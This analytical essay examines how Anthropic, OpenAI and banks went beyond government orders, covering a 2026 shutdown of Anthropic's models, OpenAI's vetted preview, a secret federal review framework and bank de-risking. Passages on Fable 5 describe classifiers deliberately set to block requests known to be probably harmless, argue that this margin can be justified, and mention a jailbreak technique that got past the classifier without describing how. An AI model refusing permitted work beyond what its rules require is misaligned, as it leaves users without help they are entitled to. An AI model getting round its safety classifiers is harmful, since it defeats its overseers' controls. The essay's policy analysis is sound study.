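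Anthropic also had good reason to think that Lutnick intended the broad reading, since he had reportedly told Amodei that evening that he wanted the models offline. That same night, Anthropic described the order as covering all access by foreign nationals. The narrow reading would have been odd, because it meant that a cabinet secretary had written to demand a licence for something the company was not doing.

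### Could Anthropic have kept its American users?

The broad reading still left citizens and permanent residents free to use the models in the United States. To serve only them, Anthropic had to identify them immediately. Websites routinely use visitors' internet addresses to block them by location. That would have stopped most people abroad, but the order also applied to the Canadian lawyer in Boston, whose internet address looks the same as her American colleague's.

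Anthropic had other options, which differ mainly in speed and in how many barred users they would have let through.

| Method | Rough time to set up | Barred users it would miss | Permitted users it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block by location | Hours | Foreign nationals in the United States; people abroad who disguise their location | Very few |
| Ask users to declare their status | A day or two | People who lie or misunderstand the question | Very few |
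| Check passports and residence cards | Several weeks | People using the model through another company's software | Citizens without a passport, or unwilling to send one |
| Serve only verified US institutions | Days for a handful, much longer for thousands | Foreign staff whom the institution fails to keep out | Individuals and most small firms |

Suppose a million people in the United States were using Fable 5, and 4% of them were foreign nationals without permanent residence. Blocking by location would have left all 40,000 of them connected. If Anthropic had also asked everyone to declare their status, and nine in ten of the barred users had answered honestly and left, 4,000 would have remained. With one violation each, the maximum fines would total about $1.5 billion. A company can face civil penalties under US export law even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules, so a customer's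 false declaration would have helped Anthropic plead for leniency, but it might still have been fined.

Declarations would have been a reasonable answer if Commerce had agreed to accept them. They were quick, and in this example they would have kept about 960,000 permitted users connected. But on a Friday evening, the company couldn't assume that officials who were threatening to prosecute it would agree.

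Checking documents would have been much more accurate. Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped to write the administration's AI plan, predicted in a post quoted by the British broadcaster LBC that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Commercial services can already check a passport from a photograph, but Anthropic would still have had to connect such a service to its accounts, decide what to do about Americans without passports (a US driving licence generally doesn't prove citizenship) and store sensitive documents safely. At Fable 5's scale, this would probably have taken at least a few weeks, and the controls lasted only 18 days.

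Checking account holders' passports would not have stopped foreigners from using the models through business accounts. Many businesses build the model into their own products, and Anthropic sees only the company's account and the requests it sends. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a foreign employee or contractor might use the model indirectly through internal tools, autonomous agents or any other system that passes requests to it. The firm advised its clients to find out which of their staff and systems could reach the two models. Each customer would have had to do that before it could honestly promise Anthropic that only Americans were using the models. Other customers bought access through Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

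Anthropic therefore had no way on the first night to keep its American users connected while reliably shutting out everyone else. Separating the two groups was hardest for Fable 5, which the company said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Mythos 5 was different because only vetted organisations had it. Some large American companies, especially defence contractors, already sort their staff by nationality to comply with other export rules. Anthropic could have asked a few of them to certify, within days, that only a team of US citizens and permanent residents would use the model. The text of the 12 June letter did not forbid this.

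When Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he also exempted "their foreign national employees", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic announced this as government approval to deploy the model to a set of US organisations. If those organisations' American staff had been free to use Mythos 5 all along, only their foreign colleagues would have needed the approval. Both the government and Anthropic seem to have treated the first letter as a ban on everybody, whatever it strictly covered. The organisations may also have had no use for a tool that part of a security team could not use.

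### Who argued that Anthropic went too far?

Hardly anyone argued outright that switching the models off for everyone was overcompliance. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* notes that Anthropic shut the model off for everyone rather than separating out a subset of users, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the company did not try to separate customers by nationality. Neither law firm says that Anthropic could have done so. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* calls the withdrawal voluntary "in a manner of speaking", and adds that the company acted under threat of penalties.

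Reddie comes closest to an accusation when he remarks that shutting off access "may also serve a political purpose", a sensible idea that he doesn't develop. If Anthropic had cut off only foreigners, American customers would have had little reason to complain to Washington. Cutting off everyone gave American companies a grievance against the government and made the order much harder to maintain. Anthropic said it believed the order was a mistake, so it would at least have noticed this effect.

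There is no evidence that Anthropic acted for that reason, and the shutdown hurt the company too. Bloomberg reported that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion. Losing its best product in every market gave investors a reason not to buy the shares. Anthropic's inability to check citizenship is enough to explain the shutdown on 12 June.

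The political explanation is more plausible for the days that followed. While the talks went on, Anthropic could have started asking customers to declare their nationality, or offered Mythos 5 to American-only teams. It may have judged that restoring access without the government's approval would wreck the negotiations. That would have been prudent, but it would also have meant withholding more than the letter required. Or it may have assigned all its engineers to fixing the jailbreak, since that would restore access for every customer at once.

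Other commentators put the responsibility on the government. The blogger thezvi presumed in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that the officials who issued the order knew what would happen in the short term. The post also quotes Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation who has little sympathy for Anthropic's policy positions, asking how the government planned to verify everyone who used the model.

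### The challenges in court and Congress

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The San Jose company makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order stopping enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the case. In the complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable and existential".

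Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and under the emergency economic powers law that underlies most US sanctions. It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency powers law protects from control. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a customer in Legion's position has to show that the department acted entirely outside its powers.

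Legion's staff lost access for two different reasons. Its software developers include Canadians working from Canada, whom the order covered as Lutnick wrote it, so better identity checks by Anthropic would not have helped them. The order did not cover Legion's American employees in San Jose, who lost Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the people it did cover. The order was meant to keep the models from hostile intelligence services, but it also covered an allied government's safety testers at the British AI Security Institute, which The Next Web says was evaluating the models when it lost them.

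No court ruling in Legion's case has been reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, so a judge had no restriction left to suspend. The government could argue that this made the case pointless, but Legion could answer that Lutnick's withdrawal letter reserved the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes this passage and points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing or appeal. The meaning of "release" is therefore as unsettled as it was in June, and the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same doubt.

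On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what specific criteria the department would apply in lifting the restriction.

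At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need their formal approval. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

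Kessler's answer may be right about 744.22, the military-intelligence regulation that is the usual basis for a letter to one company. But the four members had asked about 4817, the statute on emerging technologies, and his answer doesn't settle that question. The lack of a review also matters to the shutdown, because officials at other departments who handle export licences every week might have asked how a company with hundreds of millions of users was supposed to find the foreigners among them, and whether it could have until Monday to comply.

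### Which explanation fits best?

If using the models counted as an export, most people who lost access lost it because of how Commerce wrote the order. Americans in the United States were the only group Anthropic cut off beyond what the order required. For Fable 5, the best explanation is that Anthropic couldn't identify them in the time available. The same explanation works for Mythos 5 on the first night, but it is less convincing by the second week, when serving a few American institutions seems to have been feasible. From then on, Anthropic's caution or its negotiating position probably played a part.

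If only the weights count as exports, the law would have required Anthropic only to keep its foreign staff away from them, and withdrawing the models from the public would have been overcompliance on a huge scale. On the intermediate view, that only certain answers are exports, Anthropic would have needed stronger filters on those answers, which it did not have ready on 12 June.

How much of the shutdown the law required therefore depends on how "release" is read, but the reading matters much less in explaining why Anthropic acted as it did. Under the broad reading that both sides worked from, some American users might have regained access within days if Commerce had promised leniency for honest mistakes and said which checks it would accept.

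## Did providers hold back models and functions that no order covered?

Lutnick's letter covered two models from one company for 18 days. In the same summer, AI companies went beyond what any published order required. OpenAI kept a new model from nearly all its customers, Anthropic's filters blocked work that Anthropic thought harmless, and the leading AI companies agreed to let the government examine their best models before release.

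A company might hold back a model that no order covers because it thinks the model is dangerous or because waiting is good business. Taken literally, the definition counts this as overcompliance too. But the company would have held the model back without any pressure from officials, so its decision isn't evidence against blunt orders.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. According to The Information, he wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit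 next model release* (2026) described it as the government's first request that an American AI company restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve customers one by one. The limit applied to all three versions of the model, including Luna, the small, cheap one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the middle version, Terra, as roughly equal to the already released GPT-5.5, so Terra's general ability is a poor reason for withholding it. However, OpenAI also reported that all three versions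 improved markedly at hacking tasks when they reasoned for longer.

OpenAI cooperated but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies and the people who defend computer systems. It said it cooperated because doing so was the best route to a broad release within weeks. Altman posted on X that the limited preview was "bad news" and that the company had been planning an open launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

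OpenAI also said in its announcement that tests can't anticipate every use of a model, and gave this uncertainty as a safety reason for stronger safeguards and a "phased release". In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't put together a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below the "critical" level in OpenAI's risk rules.

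Altman's post is probably the better guide to what OpenAI would have done if left alone, since a company that wanted a restricted preview for its own reasons would be unlikely to call it bad news. The timing doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's own safety work would have finished at about the same time as the government's. The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with executives, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of testing by people before launch.

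A launch plan written before officials made their request would be better evidence, as would the list of customers. Roytburg and Nolan describe a process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback, so if officials turned down companies that OpenAI considered safe, the officials were responsible for the caution.

OpenAI also had a business reason to cooperate. Cooperating delayed it by 13 days. Suppose refusing would have risked an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's. If a day of shutdown is as bad for the company as a day of delay, cooperating is the better choice only when the risk is above 72%. But shutting down a model after launch also hurts customers who have built it into their products. If that makes each day of shutdown three times as bad, the threshold falls to 24%. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI's managers could easily have thought the risk was that high,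 even without a written order.

AI companies sometimes restrict a model on their own judgement. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI chose such partners themselves until the summer. For GPT-5.6, officials had a say over each partner. David Sacks defended the controls on Anthropic in mid-June, but by the end of the month he was warning that limits on access to the best American models departed from Trump's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

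### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic also restricted which requests Fable 5 could answer. In its post on the model's return, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

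The margin catches dangerous requests that look almost innocent. It also limits the damage from a jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier gets help only with something that was very likely harmless.

In an invented example, users send a million coding requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A narrow classifier catches 90 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000. A classifier with a wide margin catches 99 but wrongly flags 3%, or about 30,000. The wide margin therefore blocks nine more dangerous requests and about 29,000 more harmless ones, or over 3,000 for each extra dangerous one. That might still be justified if one successful attack could take down a hospital's network, especially since a blocked Fable 5 user gets an answer from a less capable model rather than a refusal.

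A wide margin also creates more opportunities for harmless bypasses. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique harmless because it unlocked routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution. If officials treat every bypass as a security failure, they penalise a company for blocks that its competitors never adopted, which gives other companies a reason to block less.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier before Fable 5 came back, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often in its post. The earlier figure of under 5% of sessions dates from launch, before the new classifier, and combines cybersecurity with biology and chemistry.

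This looks like the clearest case of a function withheld because of government pressure. By its own account, Anthropic was blocking behaviour it didn't think dangerous, and officials had already judged its first round of changes inadequate. It also had a strong commercial reason to accept a stricter filter, which helped put its best product back on sale. Anthropic may have been more worried about the technique than it admitted, since it had a strong incentive to play down a flaw in its own product.

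The June dispute was about hacking, so biology is a useful comparison. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and useful biology can look much the same (making a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen), so Anthropic started with a broad filter and planned to narrow it.

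On 7 August it announced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model, Opus 5, in its tests. Its staff had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from internal and outside experts, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results or understand their symptoms. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

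The 85% figure suggests that, two months after launch, Anthropic was willing to answer most of the biology requests it had blocked at launch. It is not a measured error rate, because some of the remaining blocks may be mistakes and some of the requests now getting through might deserve a block.

Anthropic's view of the risk seems to explain the biology blocks better than government pressure does, but commercial reasons also mattered. Anthropic says that without the broad filter, it would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. The filter frustrated biologists but let everyone else use the model sooner. Counting blocked requests overstates how much Anthropic withheld, because the alternative was to release nothing during that time.

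The August update doesn't cover the cybersecurity classifier. Weekly rates of wrongful blocks by subject would help show why Anthropic made it stricter. A jump in blocked coding requests on 1 July, with biology unchanged, would suggest that government pressure was the reason. If Anthropic then relaxed the coding filter as soon as it had a more precise one, that would look more like its handling of biology. If it had a more precise filter ready but kept the strict one until officials agreed to a change, government pressure would have continued after the controls ended.

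### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

Trump's executive order of 2 June left officials to write the framework for its voluntary reviews. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" before handing it over, and both the government and selected "trusted partners" would get early access. The order states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

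The order gives developers little certainty about the process. The tests of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond and gives developers few ways to challenge a decision.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They reviewed it with companies at the White House on 4 August but refused to publish it. An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

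Public information about the framework comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings. The framework excludes open-weight models and applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, a company must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. That could be expensive for a company whose engineers would otherwise be using the model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which would at least shorten the period of limited access.

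Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Allen (2026) announced the group's lawsuit in early September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government reached an agreement with the group that month but still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

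One of the exemptions the government claimed for those seven pages protects classified information, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. Perhaps only parts of the document are classified, but the government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out anything to release.

Critics on the left and the right call the arrangement licensing in practice. The progressive Center for American Progress has made this argument, as has the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, whose *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Timothy B. Lee reached the same conclusion when OpenAI followed Anthropic, in *The US now has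 a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that officials now set the standards for powerful models, decide who gets early access and influence the release date, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. That example makes a request hard to refuse, though Conner doesn't claim that any one step amounts to a licence. He also worries about favouritism, and suggests that a secret list of trusted partners could include one political party's national committee and leave out the other's before an election. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to define the power and the courts to be able to review its use.

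The administration denies that it approves model releases. A White House official told CNBC that companies choose whether to take part in testing and meetings, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. No statute makes it illegal to release a model without the review, so the official is right in that sense. The statement is much harder to reconcile with Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval. A person familiar with the plans also told CNBC that the White House would decide which companies could use new models through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it launched in July for finding and fixing security flaws.

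Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the government review would be risky, particularly if someone raised a safety concern after release (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). There may be no penalty for skipping the review itself. But a company that skipped it and then had its model jailbroken could expect much less patience from officials than one that had let them test the model first.

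The framework's vague definitions could lead companies to submit models it was never meant to cover. Ramkumar reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not. A company near the threshold can't know which side officials would place it on, so it may submit a model if it thinks they are watching closely, just as the provider in the ten-group example stopped short of an uncertain limit. Voluntary submissions from Meta or SpaceX would be some evidence of this, though those companies might also submit models to get officials' endorsement. Smaller labs told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with the government's approval, so the biggest companies could have a commercial reason to want a review.

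Anthropic went further than the framework on the day the controls ended. It promised the government expanded early access to its models, Anthropic staff to work alongside official testers, a significant amount of computing power for government research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of this continued work that began nearly two years earlier, so not all of it resulted from the June order, but Anthropic announced the new commitments together with the return of its models. It also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, which would prevent a competitor from gaining an advantage by cooperating less.

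Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists some of what outsiders still didn't know in October: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy makes later launches hard to interpret. Anthropic released the current versions of Fable and Mythos after officials had completed the framework, and Mythos is still restricted. But Anthropic had also restricted Mythos in April, when it was choosing the partners itself, so we can't tell from the restriction alone who wanted it.

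A smooth launch is equally ambiguous because it could follow a month of government testing that both sides kept quiet, a brief conversation, or no contact at all. If a company openly released a covered model without the review and officials did nothing, the administration's description would look much more accurate. If a company refused the review and then received a letter like Lutnick's, that would be strong evidence for the critics. Without either event, outsiders would need to know when each company submitted its model, when officials responded, and whether the company changed its launch date or customer list as a result.

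## What does de-risking by banks show?

The controls on Anthropic were too brief to show how companies and their customers adapt to a lasting restriction. Banks have faced pressure over money laundering for more than two decades, so economists have had time to study their response. Many banks have dropped or refused whole classes of customers instead of judging each customer's risk, a practice the industry calls de-risking. The best evidence comes from cases in which banks stopped serving other banks.

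### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a Croatian furniture maker sells chairs to a shop in Ohio. The two firms' banks usually have no accounts with each other, so the shop's money goes through a large New York bank where the Croatian bank keeps a dollar account. The New York bank adds the money to that account, and the Croatian bank credits the furniture maker. In this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the New York bank is the correspondent and the Croatian bank is the respondent. Correspondents also provide letters of credit, which guarantee that an exporter will be paid if it ships the goods, so firms can trade without trusting each other.

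The New York bank has never met the furniture maker and relies heavily on the Croatian bank's checks. If the chairs don't exist and the payment is drug money, the New York bank has helped to launder it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects correspondent banks to find out who is behind each payment. Governments enforced such rules weakly until after the 2008 financial crisis.

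In June 2014 the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest earlier fine had been $1.9 billion and that BNP had set aside only $1.1 billion. The US Justice Department also made clear that it could prosecute over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the American financial system.

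Checking customers became more expensive too. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British bank's estimate that enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent relationship. Maintaining one normally cost no more than £2,400. A relationship that brought in £5,000 would therefore become unprofitable if it needed enhanced checks, even if the respondent bank was honest.

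### How far did correspondents retreat?

Most banks send international payment instructions through the SWIFT messaging network, whose records show which banks deal with each other. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, used these records to count active correspondents, meaning foreign banks that had exchanged payment messages with a given country's banks. The number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018. The number of country pairs with a direct link fell by about 9%, from 10,800 to 9,800.

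Central bankers on the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI, 2023) extended the count to 2022. By then North America had lost 19% of its correspondents and the rest of the Americas 47%. Melanesia, the group of Pacific countries that includes Fiji and Vanuatu, had lost 63%. The losses were gradual. Africa lost 0.5% of its correspondents in 2012 and 5.8% in 2016, its worst year.

CPMI had promised annual figures only until 2023 and considers that promise fulfilled. In October 2025 an official of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, still used the 2011–22 figures in a speech (Smets 2025, *Cross-border payments*). There is therefore no comparable public count for the years after 2022.

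A country can lose correspondent banks without losing access to payments. The worldwide value of payments rose while the number of correspondents fell. Albania lost 43% of its foreign counterparties between 2011 and 2022, yet its payment volume more than doubled. A country whose banks had 50 correspondents may manage with 30, but a country with three can't lose many before its payments suffer.

Rice and von Peter also looked at which countries' banks held deposits with each other in 2018, to see whether money could still move between any two countries. Of nearly 46,000 country pairs, at least 14% had a direct link, 74% could connect through one other country, and 6% needed two. Eight places could not receive payments by any of these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. Complete isolation was therefore rare, but these are only possible routes, and a bank along the way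 might refuse the payment or charge too much for it.

### What happened to exporters?

Borchert and colleagues studied firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They surveyed local banks about whether and when they had lost a correspondent bank, and linked those banks to firms' accounts. They paired each exporter affected by a loss with an unaffected exporter in the same country and industry whose size, productivity and past exports were similar.

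Two of the researchers gave later estimates in *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column reprinted by the Tanzanian publisher IPP Media. When a firm's main bank lost a correspondent, the firm's chance of continuing to export fell by 5 percentage points in the short term and by 20 points after four years. Its export revenue after four years was 57% lower than that of similar firms. Some firms made up for the loss by selling more at home, but many others shrank, laid off staff or closed.

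These effects are surprisingly large for the loss of a single correspondent, and their size is uncertain. The 2023 version, which compared towns rather than individual banks' customers, put the fall in the chance of exporting at 35 percentage points after four years. It also used two statistical methods to check whether affected firms were already on a different path before the loss, and one found no difference while the other found a small one. Still, the direction of the result seems solid, and the *Review of Financial Studies* has accepted the paper. The latest summary, in *Broken Relationships* by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered most.

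The result suggests a displacement rate well below 100%. If the exporters had moved to another bank, or arranged payment outside the banks, their exports would have held up. A good part of the blocked trade evidently stopped, at least for these exporters, though their foreign customers may have bought elsewhere. Affected firms suffered less when more of their industry had also lost correspondent banks, which Borchert and colleagues suggest is because buyers had fewer unaffected suppliers to turn to.

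### What happened to countries on the grey list?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists of countries whose controls on money laundering are inadequate. Banks can still legally send money to a country on the "grey list", but they expect regulators to want closer checks. Collin and colleagues examined monthly SWIFT payments from 2004 to mid-2014 and found that countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world after being listed. The number they sent did not change consistently.

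Some of the missing payments were presumably lawful ones that banks refused because checking them cost too much. Others may have been laundering, in which case the listing worked as intended. SWIFT's counts don't show how many payments were of each kind.

Collin and colleagues found that payments from countries with weak controls were more likely to decline, and found no sign that payments from strictly regulated countries fell most. This fits badly with the idea that banks refuse customers because they fear fines, since that fear should be greatest where regulators are strict. However, *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) reports that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries. Perhaps a large bank in a strict country already has the staff to make the checks and passes on the cost,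 while a bank with poor systems stops sending the payments. That would fit the earlier point that the fixed cost of checking weighs most on small providers, but neither study tests this explanation.

There is also evidence that the rules did some good. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, uses the staggered timing of the FATF's country evaluations to estimate the effect of stronger standards. Trade between countries fell by 4%, mostly in goods that launderers favour, which looks more like competent screening than blanket refusal. Foreign investment rose by 8% and detected laundering cases rose by 37%, but the paper found no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking.

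### Where did the excluded customers go?

When it published its first de-risking strategy, the US Treasury warned that the practice drives financial activity out of the regulated system (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023)). If so, investigators lose track of the money they most want to follow. But there is much better evidence that customers moved between banks than that they left banking.

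Borchert and colleagues found that American and German banks' share of all correspondents fell from 73% in 2013 to 60% in 2019. Banks from other countries filled only part of the gap, and payments took longer, more expensive routes. Respondents that kept their access reported paying 35% more on average in 2019 than in 2017. These figures come from a survey of 91 banks in Central and Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and North Africa, so they may not hold elsewhere.

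People in the industry often say that rejected customers, especially small money transfer companies, end up at smaller banks with weaker controls. That is plausible, but the figures on correspondent banks don't establish it, because they record changes in where the banks were based, not in their size or the quality of their checks. Rice and von Peter thought the cost of compliance might instead concentrate the business in a few very large banks, which can spread the cost over more customers.

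Charities provide the clearest reports of a move to cash. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) surveyed American charities that work abroad, and many said they carried cash when banks delayed or refused their transfers. Cash is easier to steal and harder to trace than a bank transfer, so this is worse for both the charities and the authorities. But the survey relied on the charities' own accounts, and it didn't measure how much money moved this way or how much cash they would have carried anyway in places with few working banks.

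Remittances to Somalia show how hard it is to follow money once it leaves the banks. Money from relatives abroad was worth more than 25% of the country's GDP, so losing a route for sending it could quickly leave families short of food. In a report cited by Collin and colleagues, Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, found that remittances between Australia and Somalia fell in 2014 and 2015 and attributed the fall to de-risking.

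Suppose recorded transfers out of Australia fall from $100 million to $80 million. The missing $20 million may never have left the country, in which case none of it was displaced. Or senders may have moved all of it into unrecorded channels, in which case the displacement rate is 100%. The recorded total is the same either way, so an investigator would need to survey the senders or the families who receive the money to tell which happened.

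One unrecorded channel is a network of brokers, often called hawala. A sender gives cash to a broker in Melbourne, who asks a partner in Mogadishu to pay the sender's family the same amount, less a fee. The brokers settle their debts later, for instance through payments in the other direction or shipments of goods, so no individual transfer has to cross the border. Many brokers are honest and some are registered with the authorities, but police can't search their records as they would a bank's.

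Rice and von Peter point out that most countries that lost correspondent banks received more in remittances in 2018 than in 2012, and suggest that some of the money may have gone through informal or other less regulated channels. The increase is weak evidence of this, because migrants may have earned more or used the correspondents that remained, and official remittance figures tend to miss informal transfers. Rice and von Peter also note that more $100 bills go to countries with high perceived corruption, but corruption could create demand for cash whether or not any correspondent has left.

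Researchers have measured customers moving to other correspondents and firms exporting less, but they have only reports and indirect signs of a move to cash and brokers. That move may not have been small, since any attempt to measure hidden payments will miss many of them, and the charities had no obvious reason to invent accounts of carrying cash that reflect badly on them. But nobody knows what share of refused payments moved to hidden channels, so anyone who claims that de-risking has made the financial system less safe overall is guessing at that share.

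### Was it the rules or the profits?

Banks close relationships for many reasons. Rice and von Peter cite a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. About 40% of banks gave a change in business strategy as a reason. About a third said relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22% mentioned compliance or reputation.

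The banks that were dropped gave more weight to regulation. In the survey by Borchert and colleagues, 37% said the main reason was that they didn't bring in enough business to justify the extra checks, and 32% blamed stricter enforcement. Only 3% mentioned weaker demand from customers. Both groups have reasons to slant their answers. A large bank may prefer to describe its withdrawal as strategic, while a bank that was dropped would rather blame American regulators than its own poor controls.

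Mergers are another possible cause, because two correspondents that merge become one in the count. Rice and von Peter found little support for this. Most of the big mergers happened before 2012. The three largest banks' share of the market grew in 70 countries after that, but this growth alone explained only 5% of the variation in losses, and its effect was not significant once the researchers accounted for other causes.

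Ordinary risk management explains more. Countries the FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost at least 20 percentage points more of their correspondent banks, and countries with growing economies and trade lost fewer. Banks evidently left places where risk was high and business was poor.

But a bank can choose sensibly between countries and still fail to distinguish between customers within each one. If it leaves a country because one local bank in five has weak controls, it also drops the four with good controls. This looks like careful screening in country-level figures. Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023) reports that small and medium-sized money service businesses, which include money transfer companies, were among the customers banks most often de-risked, as the theory of overcompliance predicts.

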